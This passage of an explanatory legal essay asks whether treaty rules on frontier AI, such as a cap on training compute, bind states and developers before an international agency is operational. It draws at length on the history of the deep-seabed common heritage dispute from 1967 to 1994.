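# Must an international AI governance body be working before its rules bind developers?

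## What do "binding" and "operational" mean here?

Researchers and governments have proposed several kinds of international body for advanced AI, such as an agency that would license large training runs, inspect data centres or decide who gets access to the most capable models. No agency with such powers exists yet. Setting one up would probably take years, while frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) release new systems every few months. There may therefore be a period when states have agreed on rules but the body meant to run them exists only formally and cannot yet do its work. International lawyers have argued about such periods for half a century, mostly over the deep seabed and the Moon.

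In a hypothetical case, forty states sign a treaty that caps any single AI training run at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. The treaty sets up an agency to check compliance with the cap. A year later, the agency has no staff, and a company in one of the forty states finishes a run that used three times the limit. Has the company broken the law?

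Whether the cap binds a company depends mostly on whether the treaty is in force, whether the company's own state has passed a statute, and how the drafters worded the cap, and less on whether the agency has staff. A rule is *binding* if it creates a legal obligation for a named addressee, even if nobody can enforce it or obeys it. For example, a speed limit on a road without cameras binds every driver, including those who exceed it. A rule is *applicable* once its start date has come and its content is complete enough to follow. *Operational* describes a body that has staff, money and procedures, and makes the decisions its founding text assigns to it.

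### How a rule becomes international law

The usual starting point is article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (the UN's main court), reproduced in Emory Libraries' *International Law Basics*. The article requires the court to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law, with judicial decisions and scholarly writings as subsidiary aids. Treaties and custom matter most for AI.

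The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Once a treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith (article 26), and that article doesn't make the duty depend on a working institution. Drafters can add that condition, because article 24 lets them decide how and when the treaty enters into force. They could choose the sixtieth ratification, ratification by the states that host the largest computing clusters, or the day the agency starts work. If they don't choose, the treaty enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented, so any one of them can block it.

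Customary international law can form without a written text. The conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) require a general practice that states accept as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it can be recent, and states must follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, not just habit. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it. Only the conduct of states, and in certain cases of international organisations, counts as practice. If all developers adopted the same safety policy, that alone would not create a customary rule, although their conduct may help in assessing what states do.

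A General Assembly vote normally creates no obligation either, except on the UN's internal business, such as its budget. Under the same conclusions, a resolution cannot by itself create a customary rule, but it can be evidence of one or help one develop. The Assembly's seabed resolutions are the classic test of how far resolutions can do this. Political accords between governments have even less legal weight, though ICLRC, a legal research centre, quotes Mathias Forteau, who is studying non-binding agreements for the UN's International Law Commission, as warning that such texts may still have some legal effect.

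### Between signature and entry into force

Signing a treaty usually does not make a state a party to it. Most large treaties also require states to ratify them, and enter into force only once enough states have done so. The forty signatures in the invented case might therefore have little legal effect.

Signature and ratification have some legal effect even before a treaty enters into force, because of article 18 of the Vienna Convention. A state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed. This duty is much weaker than a duty to obey the cap. One company's run above the cap probably would not defeat the treaty's purpose, but a government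 that hurried its developers through a decade's worth of giant runs before the start date would find its conduct much harder to defend.

Article 25 lets states go further by agreeing to apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force. Under the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), provisional application creates a legally binding obligation unless the states agree otherwise, and a breach engages the state's international responsibility. The Commission's special rapporteur had already found that states took these effects for granted and saw them as going beyond the article 18 duty.

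Provisional application is weaker than entry into force because a state can normally end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to join the treaty. The International Law Commission deliberately set no notice period. States also do not have to use provisional application at all, and it does not allow governments to bypass their own parliaments.

Under the Guide, states can apply part of a treaty before it formally begins, and the Commission lists the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions among its examples. An AI treaty could therefore apply its cap from signature and leave its licensing chapter for later. Monitoring bodies may also start work during this provisional stage.

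### How a treaty reaches a company

The obligations discussed so far fall on states. States can place duties directly on private persons, as they have in international criminal law, but a treaty on technology or trade usually binds only the governments that join it and leaves them to bind their companies. Governments can do this by statute or by making licences conditional on compliance. In some countries, courts can also apply a treaty directly if the constitution allows it and the text is precise enough. A contract with an international body can also bind a company.

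The rules for deep-seabed mining use several of these at once. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts mining in "the Area", the seabed and subsoil beyond national jurisdiction, under the International Seabed Authority ("the Authority"), established in November 1994. A mining company needs a state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority. *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction* (Egede and Charles, 2021) reports that the Authority had awarded 31 contracts to 22 contractors. Article 139 of the convention, quoted in *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (Centre for International Law, 2019), requires states to ensure that companies with their nationality, or under their effective control or that of their nationals, follow the convention's rules for the Area.

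The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read "ensure" as only a duty of due diligence. According to the tribunal's press summary, ITLOS (2011), the sponsoring state must make its best possible efforts to secure compliance. A contractor can therefore break the rules without its sponsor being in breach.

For a training cap, the chain would run from treaty to state to statute or licence to developer, and it can snap at any link:

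- The state never joined. A treaty creates no obligations for outsiders without their consent (article 34 of the Vienna Convention), though a rule in it can reach them later as custom.
- The state joined and passed no statute. It cannot plead its own domestic law as an excuse (article 27), so it answers to the other parties. The company, in most legal systems, has no new duty.
- The statute misses the developer. A cap tied to the place of incorporation fails against a company that incorporates elsewhere and rents chips abroad, which is presumably why the seabed drafters added effective control to nationality.
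- The statute reaches the developer and nobody measures anything. At this link the duty survives intact, and the doubt is only about obedience.

An agency's lack of staff directly damages the last link. It damages the earlier links only if someone has made them depend on the agency, as a contract with the agency does.

### Compute thresholds and model access rules

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a duty or a ban applies. Existing AI laws use thresholds to trigger duties, while the cap in the example uses one as a ban. One advantage of compute thresholds is that developers can estimate the computation themselves. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on), and then by six. A model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ tokens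 would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly over the cap.

The rule of thumb covers the main training pass, but a treaty would also have to settle whether to count later reinforcement learning, computation spent generating training data, or a single run split between two companies. Until it does, the cap is hard to apply to a company near the limit, though not to one that is over by a factor of three.

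"Model access" covers three kinds of rule. A *use rule* determines who may use a frontier model, for instance by keeping its strongest hacking abilities from the general public. An *inspection rule* determines who may examine the model, such as government testers before release. A *sharing rule* requires the developer to make the model or its benefits available to others, perhaps to states that could not train one. A developer can comply with a simple use rule by refusing customers, but it cannot comply with an inspection rule until there is an inspector. A sharing rule also raises the question of who gets how much.

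### The stages of a body's life

An AI agency would pass through roughly six stages, and at each stage whether a rule is binding, whether it is applicable and whether it is obeyed are separate questions. Asking only whether the agency "exists" leaves out most of what matters. The table follows the invented treaty through these stages, assuming no provisional application.

| Stage | Binding? | Applicable? | Obeyed? |
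|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on paper | Article 18 restraint only, for states | No | Any compliance is voluntary |
| Legally established (treaty in force) | Yes for member states; for companies, once national law follows | A plain numerical cap, yes; a licensing duty, in dispute | Only national authorities can check |
| Staffed | No change | Duties to report to the agency now have a recipient | Staff can ask questions and compare reports |
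| Rules adopted | More duties, if the treaty lets the agency make them | Counting methods and forms fill the gaps | Developers know what compliance looks like |
| Deciding cases | Licences or contracts can bind companies directly | Licensing duties work in full | Decisions leave a record |
| Verifying | No change | No change | Outsiders can find out |

Real bodies do not go through these steps in order, and different parts of the same body can be at different steps. Egede and Charles describe the Authority's Enterprise, an organ intended to be an international mining company, as still not operational in 2021, with the Authority's secretariat carrying out its limited functions in the meantime. Similarly, an agency could be granting licences while its inspectorate has no staff.

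If the treaty is in force and a national statute repeats the cap, the company in the example has broken national law, and it is no defence that the agency isn't working yet. If the treaty is in force but there is no such statute, the wrongdoer is probably the company's government rather than the company. If the treaty has been signed but is not yet in force, the run is very likely lawful unless a national law already forbids it.

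The answer is less clear if the treaty forbids runs above 10²⁶ FLOP *without a licence from the agency*, and the agency cannot yet issue one. Either every such run is unlawful until the agency opens, or the requirement has no effect until someone can grant a licence. The International Court of Justice (1996), in its opinion on nuclear weapons, observed that states make particular weapons illegal by prohibiting them, and that the absence of an authorisation does not by itself make them illegal. That would help a developer if the treaty did not address the interval before the agency opens. It helps much less here, because this treaty does contain a prohibition, with an exception that nobody can use yet. Drafters who want a standstill during that interval would do well to state it explicitly.

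### Common heritage, where the dispute began

The dispute over unfinished institutions developed around the *common heritage of mankind* ("humankind" in newer texts), the principle that nobody may appropriate certain areas or resources beyond national jurisdiction and that their use must benefit all. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, brought it to prominence in a 1967 speech on the seabed that also called for a special agency to act as trustee. The legal scholar Jennifer Frakes divides the principle into five elements: no state or private owner may appropriate the area, representatives of all nations manage its resources, everyone shares in the benefits, weapons and military installations are banned, and the present generation preserves the area for later ones.

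A state can decide on its own not to claim the seabed or put weapons there, but joint management involves other states and practically requires an agency. If the principle includes management by all, one can argue that it binds nobody until that agency exists, or that nobody may use the resource until then. Benefit sharing depends on the same agency, since someone has to work out the shares. Both arguments persist because the principle is vague. Egede and Charles note that lawyers still disagree on whether it means common ownership or common management.

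Frontier models are private property inside national borders, so the principle does not cover them as it covers the seabed. But the same kind of problem arises whenever a treaty combines a restraint that each party can follow on its own with a scheme that only an institution can run.

### Three positions

The **body-first position** holds that a rule binds, or should bind, only once the institution that administers it is working. Its defenders argue that states accept the rule and the institution together, so a state that accepts a cap in return for inspection of its rivals has not agreed to a cap without inspection. They also argue that it is unfair to hold a developer to an unfinished standard.

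The **rule-first position** is that a rule binds, or should bind, immediately, and the institution can follow. On this view, obligation comes from consent or custom, and an inspector only checks who has complied. Defenders also worry that if the duty has to wait for the body, anyone who dislikes the duty can delay it by withholding the body's funding.

Under the **split position**, prohibitions can bind at once, because compliance means not doing something, while duties that need administration wait for the administrator. Some clauses mix the two, like the cap with a licence exception, and people who agree on the principle can still disagree about how to classify them.

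"Binds, or should bind" covers two separate arguments, one about what the law is and one about what drafters ought to write. A lawyer can hold that a treaty in force binds its parties today, even without a working agency, and also think its drafters were foolish to let it start so soon. Body-first also leaves open what rules apply until the institution is ready. Developers might be free to carry on, or a moratorium might hold. A company with a training run scheduled for next month could go ahead in the first case but not in the second.

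## Did the common heritage of the seabed bind states before an authority existed?

Between 1967 and 1982, governments argued over which rules applied to the deep seabed before any international body existed to license mining there. Mining companies were working out how to lift manganese nodules, small lumps of metal ore, from the ocean floor. Most developing countries came to hold that the common heritage principle already forbade mining until states agreed on an international regime. The governments whose companies hoped to mine replied that they could go ahead in the meantime, and they had the better legal argument about mining. But a narrower rule, that no state may claim the deep seabed as its own, almost certainly bound states long before the International Seabed Authority opened in 1994.

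### From Malta's proposal to a moratorium

The dispute began when the Permanent Mission of Malta to the United Nations sent its *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* on 17 August 1967. Malta wanted a declaration and a treaty that would reserve the deep seabed for peaceful purposes. In the accompanying memorandum, quoted in Brown's *Freedom of the High Seas Versus the Common Heritage of Mankind* (1983), Malta proposed that no state be allowed to appropriate the area, that anyone exploiting it be required to safeguard the interests of mankind, and that the net profits be used mainly to develop poor countries.

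When Arvid Pardo presented the idea that November, he chose not to spell out its legal and economic content, according to *The Economics of the Common Heritage*, a typescript in Dalhousie University's archives. He later explained that the international community, not individual states, had to define it. That was sensible diplomacy, but it created a legal problem because nobody could comply with the parts of the principle that were still undefined.

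One part of the common heritage principle, the ban on claiming the deep seabed, needed little definition. Edvard Hambro of Norway argued as early as 1969 that international law already ruled out any such claim. Other governments tied the principle to an institution from the start. In a United Nations debate on 10 November 1969, Denmark accepted the common heritage in the sense that the UN should take exclusive responsibility for how states explored and used the area.

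Five weeks later, the UN General Assembly (1969) adopted what lawyers call the Moratorium Resolution. It declared that, "pending the establishment" of an international regime with suitable machinery, states and persons "are bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" on the deep seabed. It added that nobody should recognise any claim to the area in the meantime. The moratorium covered companies as well as states, but both could still explore. The drafters did not settle what would end the moratorium. "Establishment" could mean a signed treaty, a treaty in force or a working agency.

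The Assembly adopted the text by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. Eight members were absent, so the votes in favour came from just under half of the membership. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. Norway's delegate thought that the ban on claims was already law, so its vote shows that a government could accept that nobody may own the seabed and still refuse to stop mining it.

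The Assembly has no general power to impose duties on states, so the words "are bound" did not make the resolution binding. The US State Department's legal adviser told a Senate subcommittee that the United States had to consider the resolution in good faith but had no obligation to carry it out. Brown, who taught international law at the University of Wales, went further, concluding that the resolution created no binding rules and gave little basis for later ones, particularly for the 28 states that had opposed it.

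### The Declaration of 1970

A year later, on 17 December, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. Its first paragraph declares that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources are the common heritage of mankind.

The Declaration contains no moratorium. Its closest provision is paragraph 4, under which all exploration and exploitation "shall be governed by the international regime to be established". This could mean that nobody may mine until the regime exists, or equally that the regime will govern mining once states have agreed on it, which leaves the rules for the years before then unsettled. The drafters could have reused the 1969 wording if they had wanted a moratorium.

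Eight of the fifteen paragraphs refer to this future regime. Paragraph 3, for instance, says nobody may acquire rights incompatible with it, which is hard to apply while nobody knows what it will contain. Paragraph 9 requires a treaty "of a universal character, generally agreed upon" to create both the regime and its machinery. Two important paragraphs don't mention the regime. Under paragraph 2, states and companies may not appropriate the area, and states may not claim sovereignty over it. Paragraph 7 requires anyone who explores or exploits it to do so for the benefit of mankind as a whole, with particular regard for developing countries. The text therefore gives some support to the idea that certain duties could start before others.

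### What governments thought they were voting for

Votes for a declaration are evidence of what states believe the law to be only if the states meant to express a belief about existing law. The explanations that delegates gave in the Assembly's First Committee in 1970, which Brown collected from the UN records, suggest that many states didn't.

In its reservations, the British delegation said that the Declaration, like any other Assembly resolution, had no binding force in itself. It also said that states had to read the Declaration as a whole, which meant that it had "no dispositive effect until we have agreement on an international regime", including a precise definition of the area. Until then, in other words, the Declaration could not settle anyone's legal rights.

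Canada regarded the common heritage at that stage "not so much as a legal principle but rather as a concept". States could later give the concept a specific legal meaning and build rules and machinery on it. According to the UN General Assembly record, Canada accepted the draft as a compromise, with reservations. Sir Laurence McIntyre of Australia called the principles general guidelines for a future regime and denied that they had "any binding or mandatory effect upon States in the meantime".

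El Salvador's statement most weakens the later claim that the Declaration had banned mining. Galindo Pohl, who had played an important part in the preparatory work, confirmed that the negotiators had clearly understood in their informal talks that the Declaration would not serve as a provisional regime. El Salvador was not one of the industrial powers preparing to mine. Peru also warned the committee against reading the text as an interim regime. The reservations are therefore hard to dismiss as a loophole that rich countries invented for themselves.

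These statements also require less than the body-first position does. Britain was waiting for states to agree on a regime and define the area, and Australia was also waiting for an international agreement. None of the five delegations asked for a working agency. Someone who shared the British view in 1970, which might be called treaty-first, could consistently have held that once a seabed treaty was in force, its prohibitions bound the parties even if the agency had no staff.

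Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe, who had led the consultations, said the draft reflected the "highest degree of agreement attainable at the present time", according to the UN General Assembly record. He later told the full Assembly that it lacked the binding force of a treaty but carried moral authority. Brown similarly thought that in December 1970 states had made a moral commitment to follow the principles in good faith when they drew up the regime, but had not yet accepted a legal rule.

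### The Group of 77's case for an immediate ban

The UN's legal office explained in 1962 that a solemn declaration creates a strong expectation that states will follow it, and that state practice may gradually turn this expectation into customary law. During the 1970s the Group of 77, the caucus of developing countries at the UN, argued that the seabed principles had become customary law in this way.

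By then the group had grown to about 119 states. In September 1978, its members and others adopted a resolution in the board of the UN's trade and development conference describing unilateral mining measures as invalid in international law. The vote was 65 to 8, with 12 abstentions. That month, a speaker for the group made a similar case at the Law of the Sea conference.

The group made its fullest argument in a letter of 23 April 1979, which its chairman passed to the conference with the Group of 77's *Letter dated 24 April 1979 from the Chairman* (1979). Twelve lawyers wrote it, from countries including Algeria, India, Jamaica, Kenya and Mexico, and five of them sat on the UN's International Law Commission. Pieced together from the long quotations in Brown's article, their reasoning ran as follows:

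1. States never had a freedom to mine the deep seabed. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas does not list it, and the customary freedom of the seas could not have covered it, because nobody was able to mine at such depths when that freedom arose.
2. The 1970 principles are binding law. Besides the 108 states that voted for them, several of the 14 that abstained later supported them, openly or by implication, and these attitudes together show an international custom.
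3. The principles form an indivisible unity. On that view, a state could hardly accept the ban on appropriation and ignore the paragraphs about the regime.
4. Even if mining had once been a freedom, the Declaration ended it. A customary freedom lasts only while states believe in it, and the Declaration expressed a conviction incompatible with that belief.
5. Only the international community as a whole can consent to a legal regime for the area, whether provisional or definitive. National mining laws are therefore unlawful, and so are "mini-treaties" among a few mining states.
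6. Governments that pass such laws in the middle of a conference on the subject are not negotiating in good faith.

The experts also said that other states would refuse to recognise companies' titles, that diplomatic protection by their home governments would have no effect, and that investors would have no legal guarantee. A bank deciding whether to finance a mining ship might have worried more about these risks than about the details of customary law.

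Under this rule-first argument, the common heritage binds at once, with the unusual result that nobody may mine while the regime is missing. The experts looked to a generally acceptable treaty, with provision for machinery, to end that situation. In the quoted passages, they did not say that the machinery had to be running first.

The group took a firmer position four months later. Carias (1979), in *Letter dated 23 August 1979 from the Chairman*, called the principles "imperative rules of international law" and said that neither national laws nor treaties among a few states could depart from them. One of them required international machinery to organise, regulate and control exploitation. If that was already law, mining would have had to wait for a body able to do those things. Wapenyi (1980), in *Carta, de fecha 29 de agosto de 1980*, restated the group's legal position to the conference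 a year later.

### The industrial states' answer

France's representative told the conference in 1978 that no government could be bound by a rule that others tried to impose on it. The representative said that France had accepted no limits on seabed mining, except any it might have accepted by treaty or through the development of custom, and that nothing in existing law prohibited reasonable mining by individual states. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States made similar statements. Japan had no plans for its own mining law, but it saw no conflict between national mining laws and the common heritage, and thought that nobody could question their legality until there was a convention.

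These governments did not reject the common heritage outright, but said repeatedly that they wanted a convention to give the idea legal precision. The British representative described interim legislation as a "temporary umbrella" to keep investment going until there was a convention, and the mining laws that several of them passed from 1980 onwards took the same approach. They maintained that mining remained a freedom of the high seas until they accepted a convention.

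The French formula is too strong if it means that each government must agree to each customary rule. Wolfrum (1983), in *The Principle of the Common Heritage of Mankind*, notes that custom does not depend on the will of every state. But the industrial states could rely on the exception for persistent objectors, since they had opposed a mining ban before the supposed rule formed and had kept objecting.

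### Who has to prove what?

The dispute depends heavily on whether states may do at sea only what the law permits or anything it doesn't forbid. In the first case, the mining states needed to find a rule permitting mining. In the second, their opponents needed to find one prohibiting it.

Brown put the burden of proof on the opponents of seabed mining. Under the traditional rule, states could use the high seas for any purpose that international law did not expressly prohibit, provided that they had reasonable regard for other users. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas lists navigation, fishing, cables and pipelines, and overflight, but introduces them with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so the list is open. This refutes most of the first step in the experts' argument, because the absence of mining from an open list proves very little, and a freedom that covers new uses does not exclude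 an activity merely because sailors once lacked the equipment for it.

Brown admitted that there was little positive evidence for a freedom to mine. The International Law Commission had mentioned the freedom to explore or exploit the subsoil in 1955. A year later it explained that it had left exploration and exploitation out of its draft because they had too little practical importance. Brown thought these remarks were unreasoned and carried little weight. His case rested on the presumption, so it did not need this evidence.

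The obvious candidate for an express prohibition was the rule against appropriating parts of the high seas. A mining company needs a site to itself, because it won't spend heavily on surveying a field of nodules that a rival can then mine. Under the arrangements for early investors that the conference adopted in 1982, a company could have up to 150,000 square kilometres and had to give back at least half. On one estimate, preparing for full production would take about 23 years, and full production would last another 20 to 24. Brown argued that this was still only a *usufruct*, a temporary right to take the produce of something one does not own. A fleet of a few ships would barely interfere with navigation, and he found persuasive the argument that exclusive use is reasonable if mining is impossible without it.

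That is the weaker half of his argument, because shipping and fishing exclude other users from a patch of sea only briefly, while a miner might exclude them from 75,000 square kilometres for two generations and remove the ore permanently. Brown conceded that this was a question of degree. The burden of proof determines how a court should rule when it can find no prohibition, but not how much exclusive use amounts to appropriation.

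In November 1974, Deepsea Ventures, an American company, filed a notice with the US Secretary of State claiming exclusive rights to a deep-sea mining site. Its lawyers relied partly on the exclusive rights that coastal states had gained to pearl, sponge and oyster beds beyond their territorial waters. Brown found the comparison strained. Those beds lay close to shore, and the coastal states' rights depended on recognition or acquiescence from other states, which a deep-sea miner could not expect when so many opposed such claims. He also argued that a company could not acquire the right by itself. In his view, only the state held a right under international law, and the company enjoyed it through the state, which could withdraw it at any time.

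The developing countries could therefore hinder seabed mining even though their votes could not make it unlawful. They could refuse to recognise a miner's claim, and an investor may want that recognition almost as much as a licence.

### Can a majority end a freedom that a minority wants to use?

The fourth step of the experts' letter is the most ambitious because it would let the Declaration extinguish an existing right. Brown bluntly restated it as the claim that a General Assembly resolution could take away the rights of a group of powerful states without their consent and over their protests. He thought this misunderstood how customary law forms, and that those who wanted to end the freedom had to prove that a new rule had replaced it.

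The evidence for a replacement rule had two gaps, one of which was whether states believed the rule was already law. Goldie argued in *A Note on Some Diverse Meanings of "The Common Heritage of Mankind"* that the Declaration has to be read together with states' explanations of their votes. The British judge Sir Robert Jennings had observed that the Declaration looked very different in light of those explanations. Goldie was firmly and openly on the American side, but the reservations of El Salvador and Peru support him on this point. He also addressed a more modest version of the developing countries' case, which held that the United States had accepted their reading of "common heritage" by voting for the Declaration, despite its own statements to the contrary. The vote is weak evidence that the United States believed in that reading, because it expressly disclaimed it.

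The case for the ban as customary law also lacked state practice. In its 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice looked for participation by the states a rule specially affects before it would accept that a treaty rule had become custom. The few states with companies preparing to mine were plainly among them, and they rejected the ban. Brown added that the five main objectors paid some 46 per cent of the UN budget, but this argument was unnecessary and poor, since contributing more to the budget gives a state no larger share in making customary law.

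Supporters of the ban could answer that mining also affects states that don't mine. Seabed nickel and cobalt might cut the export earnings of developing countries that mine the same metals on land. And if only likely miners counted as specially affected, a handful of states could veto any rule designed to restrain them. This is a fair objection to a crude version of the test, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence of state practice. Commercial mining hadn't begun, so there was no record of states holding back because they thought the law required it, and the experts had to rely mainly on votes and speeches. Repeating a resolution doesn't solve that problem. One scholar whom Brown quotes wondered whether a thirtieth resolution strengthens the earlier ones or draws attention to their failure.

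Positions changed over the decade. According to Goldie, the Canadian ambassador Alan Beesley denounced the new American mining law in July 1980 as contrary to the common heritage, which Canada had declined to call a legal principle ten years earlier. But Beesley still said the concept "will emerge from this Conference", which suggests that he did not consider it a rule already in force.

A majority can create a customary rule for itself and for states that acquiesce, but it could not take away the freedom to mine the seabed from states that had objected throughout. Those states rejected a ban on mining before an authority existed, but they voted for the ban on appropriating the seabed and said they supported the idea that it should benefit everyone.

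### Brown's split argument

Brown used this difference to build a middle position, which he offered as an argument worth considering more than as a firm finding.

He separated the fundamental principle of common heritage from any detailed scheme for carrying it out. The conference had considered several different schemes, any of which could have counted as a legitimate version of the principle. The 1970 Declaration was one model and the 1982 Convention another. The industrial states had voted for the Declaration, promised to work towards a convention based on the principle, and included revenue-sharing funds and levies on miners in their own laws. He suggested that this conduct amounted to accepting the principle, though not either scheme.

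If the Declaration bound states before an authority existed, they already had two duties. They could not appropriate the seabed area or claim sovereign rights over it (paragraph 2), and they had to carry out mining for the benefit of mankind, with particular regard for developing countries (paragraph 7). Paragraphs 4 and 9, on the regime and its machinery, would not take away their interim right to mine until they had accepted a precise regime. Until then, they could mine lawfully if they met both duties.

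Brown's view is close to the split position, although he divided the rules in a slightly different place. Paragraph 7 imposes a positive duty to share benefits. On Brown's account, it could bind states even before anyone was able to work out the shares, because it was so vague that each state could choose how to comply. An American or British fund for developing countries might be enough.

He conceded that the argument rested on "shaky foundations" because the industrial states had always insisted that mining would remain a freedom of the high seas until they accepted a convention. It is hard to infer from a government's conduct that it has accepted a limit when it stated a reservation each time. He also doubted that the argument would achieve much even if it succeeded. It would forbid the industrial states from claiming the seabed, which they did not want to do, and require them to consider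 developing countries' interests, which they could say they already did through their funds. Those funds were meant to be short-lived, and it was unclear whether any developing country would receive the money when they closed.

Brown's argument has another difficulty, which he didn't discuss. In answering the Group of 77's experts, he had agreed that the principles formed an indivisible unity and had described the common heritage as their "sum total", but a few pages later he separated paragraphs 2 and 7 from the rest. He could reply that the later argument concerned what the industrial states had accepted, not what the Declaration as a whole meant, but the two passages are still hard to reconcile. The British delegation had also insisted on reading the Declaration as a whole, and had concluded that none of it took effect before agreement on a regime. Both sides could therefore appeal to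 indivisibility, since it is consistent with all the principles binding immediately and with all of them waiting for a regime.

The duty not to appropriate the seabed has a firmer legal basis than his doubts suggest, because it predates the common heritage principle. Wolfrum points out that the 1958 Convention on the High Seas already prohibited claims of sovereignty over the deep seabed, so he called this part of the common heritage legally trifling. The rules that most clearly bound states before the Authority existed were therefore largely older law. States had not yet agreed how to carry out the new parts, joint management and a share of the proceeds.

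### Is a manager part of the principle?

A more theoretical argument for requiring a body first is that international management is part of the definition of the common heritage principle. Taylor observes in *The Common Heritage of Mankind* that the principle's scope, content and legal status remain in dispute. Writers who link the principle to an institution may mean that the law must provide for a body at some point, that the body must exist before the principle binds states, or that it must be working before anyone may use the resource.

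Wolfrum made the first of these claims, with a qualification. He listed setting up international machinery among the elements of the principle, and thought the principle envisages an institutional framework for all states. But he called an organisation with powers over the resources "no peremptory consequence" of it. In his view, states could administer the common heritage themselves, and without an organisation each would act as an organ of the international community. On this account, a state can owe duties under the principle even when no agency exists.

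Wolfrum went much further than Brown and thought that the common heritage principle had already become customary law in its general content. He compared it to sovereign equality and the freedom of the high seas, which bind states without settling every detail. In his view, each state could decide how to make its activities benefit mankind, for instance by joining with others, working with one partner, or distributing revenue or information. But he found no agreement on the specific duties of miners, and so concluded that there was no moratorium on mining. Although he and Brown disagreed about how much of the principle was law in 1983, both thought that the law did not forbid interim mining.

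Wolfrum's evidence for the general principle is open to question. He relied on statements at the conference and in other UN bodies, on national mining laws, and on the similar outline of the 1979 Moon Agreement. Yet he rejected the argument for a moratorium partly because negotiations do not in themselves create norms. He could defend treating the two differently because states agreed on the general principle but not on a moratorium. Even so, much of his evidence still came from statements made during negotiations.

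The strongest claim about management comes from a 1976 study, quoted by Goldie, by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, an intergovernmental legal body. The study treats the seabed's resources as the joint, undivided property of all nations. On this view, an international authority would have to control mining effectively, and no state or company could mine except on the authority's behalf. Wolfrum, citing another scholar, notes that the idea of joint property fits the French and Spanish texts better than the English one, because *patrimoine* and *patrimonio* suggest ownership more strongly than "heritage" does. If all nations own the resources jointly, it is natural to think that none may mine them before the owners have appointed a manager.

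That claim requires a functioning authority before anyone mines, so the principle must already be binding if it is to keep miners out in the meantime. The same is true of Carias's statement for the Group of 77. Jennifer Frakes's definition includes management by representatives of all nations, but leaves open whether the other elements must wait for that management to exist. None of these writers claims that states were free to appropriate the seabed until an agency was operating.

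The supporters of an authority also disagreed about what it should do. Wolfrum reports that Malta's 1971 draft treaty gave it only regulatory and supervisory tasks, while Tanzania and thirteen Latin American states wanted it to do all the mining itself. Another German lawyer, Wolfgang Graf Vitzthum, thought that such a monopoly went beyond the common heritage principle. Since states were proposing such different institutions, customary law is unlikely to have already contained a duty to mine only through one of them.

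### The Convention changes the argument

The conference adopted its convention on 30 April 1982, and most of the participating states signed it that December. The United States and several other industrial powers declined to sign. The convention settled, for its parties, much of what the Declaration had left open. Under article 137, nobody may acquire or exercise rights to the minerals except under the convention's scheme, which makes mining depend on the Authority.

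In 1980, Chile tried to have the conference declare the common heritage a peremptory norm, one that no treaty can override. According to Wolfrum, this led to article 311(6), which prohibits amendments to the principle and departures from it. The article binds states that join the convention but has much less effect on other states, which could still say that they had never agreed to the principle in that form.

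Some signatories claimed that the convention would limit even states that stayed out. On the eve of the signing, Nigeria's attorney general told the conference that no national law or mini-treaty could give good title to seabed minerals while a global convention existed. Wolfrum thought the convention would not bind outsiders even after it entered into force. That required only 60 ratifications, and he thought that letting 60 states legislate for all the others would contradict both established law and the common heritage principle itself. States that stayed out could go on mining under national law, subject to the principle's general duties. States that joined would be bound by a treaty rather than a contested resolution, and the treaty's ban on mining outside the scheme would take effect whether or not the Authority was ready to issue a contract.

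## How did the seabed rules work while the authority was unfinished?

The 1982 convention's ban on mining outside its own scheme took twelve years to enter into force. The International Seabed Authority didn't exist during those years, and it has been incomplete ever since. In late 2026 it still had no rules for commercial mining. States kept more of the regime going through both periods than one might expect, mostly with stopgaps. Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially in either period, but that is weaker evidence that the law worked than it seems, because for much of the time mining probably wouldn't have been profitable.

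### A temporary body, 1982 to 1994

The conference knew that ratification would be slow, so it adopted two resolutions along with the convention. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) describes them as interim arrangements for the years before the Authority existed. Two of the three write as insiders, since Satya Nandan chaired the group that negotiated the 1994 changes to the regime and then became the Authority's first secretary-general, and Michael Lodge was the Authority's first legal adviser.

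Resolution I created a Preparatory Commission of states that had signed the convention. It met from 1983 to 1994 and drafted rules for the future Authority. Resolution II gave it something to administer straight away, a scheme for *pioneer investors* that had already spent heavily on exploring for nodules:

1. A state that had signed the convention certified that the applicant had spent at least $30 million on such work before 1983. Developing countries had until 1985.
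2. The applicant proposed an area large enough for two mining operations, divided into two parts of equal estimated value.
3. The Commission kept one part for the future Authority and gave the applicant the exclusive right to explore the other.
4. The investor handed back portions of its area over the next eight years.
5. Commercial mining had to wait for the convention to enter into force and for the Authority to approve it. Paragraph 13 of the resolution required the Authority to honour whatever rights the Commission had granted.

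The Commission registered India in August 1987 and French, Japanese and Soviet investors that December. China followed, then a mostly eastern European group called Interoceanmetal, and finally South Korea in August 1994.

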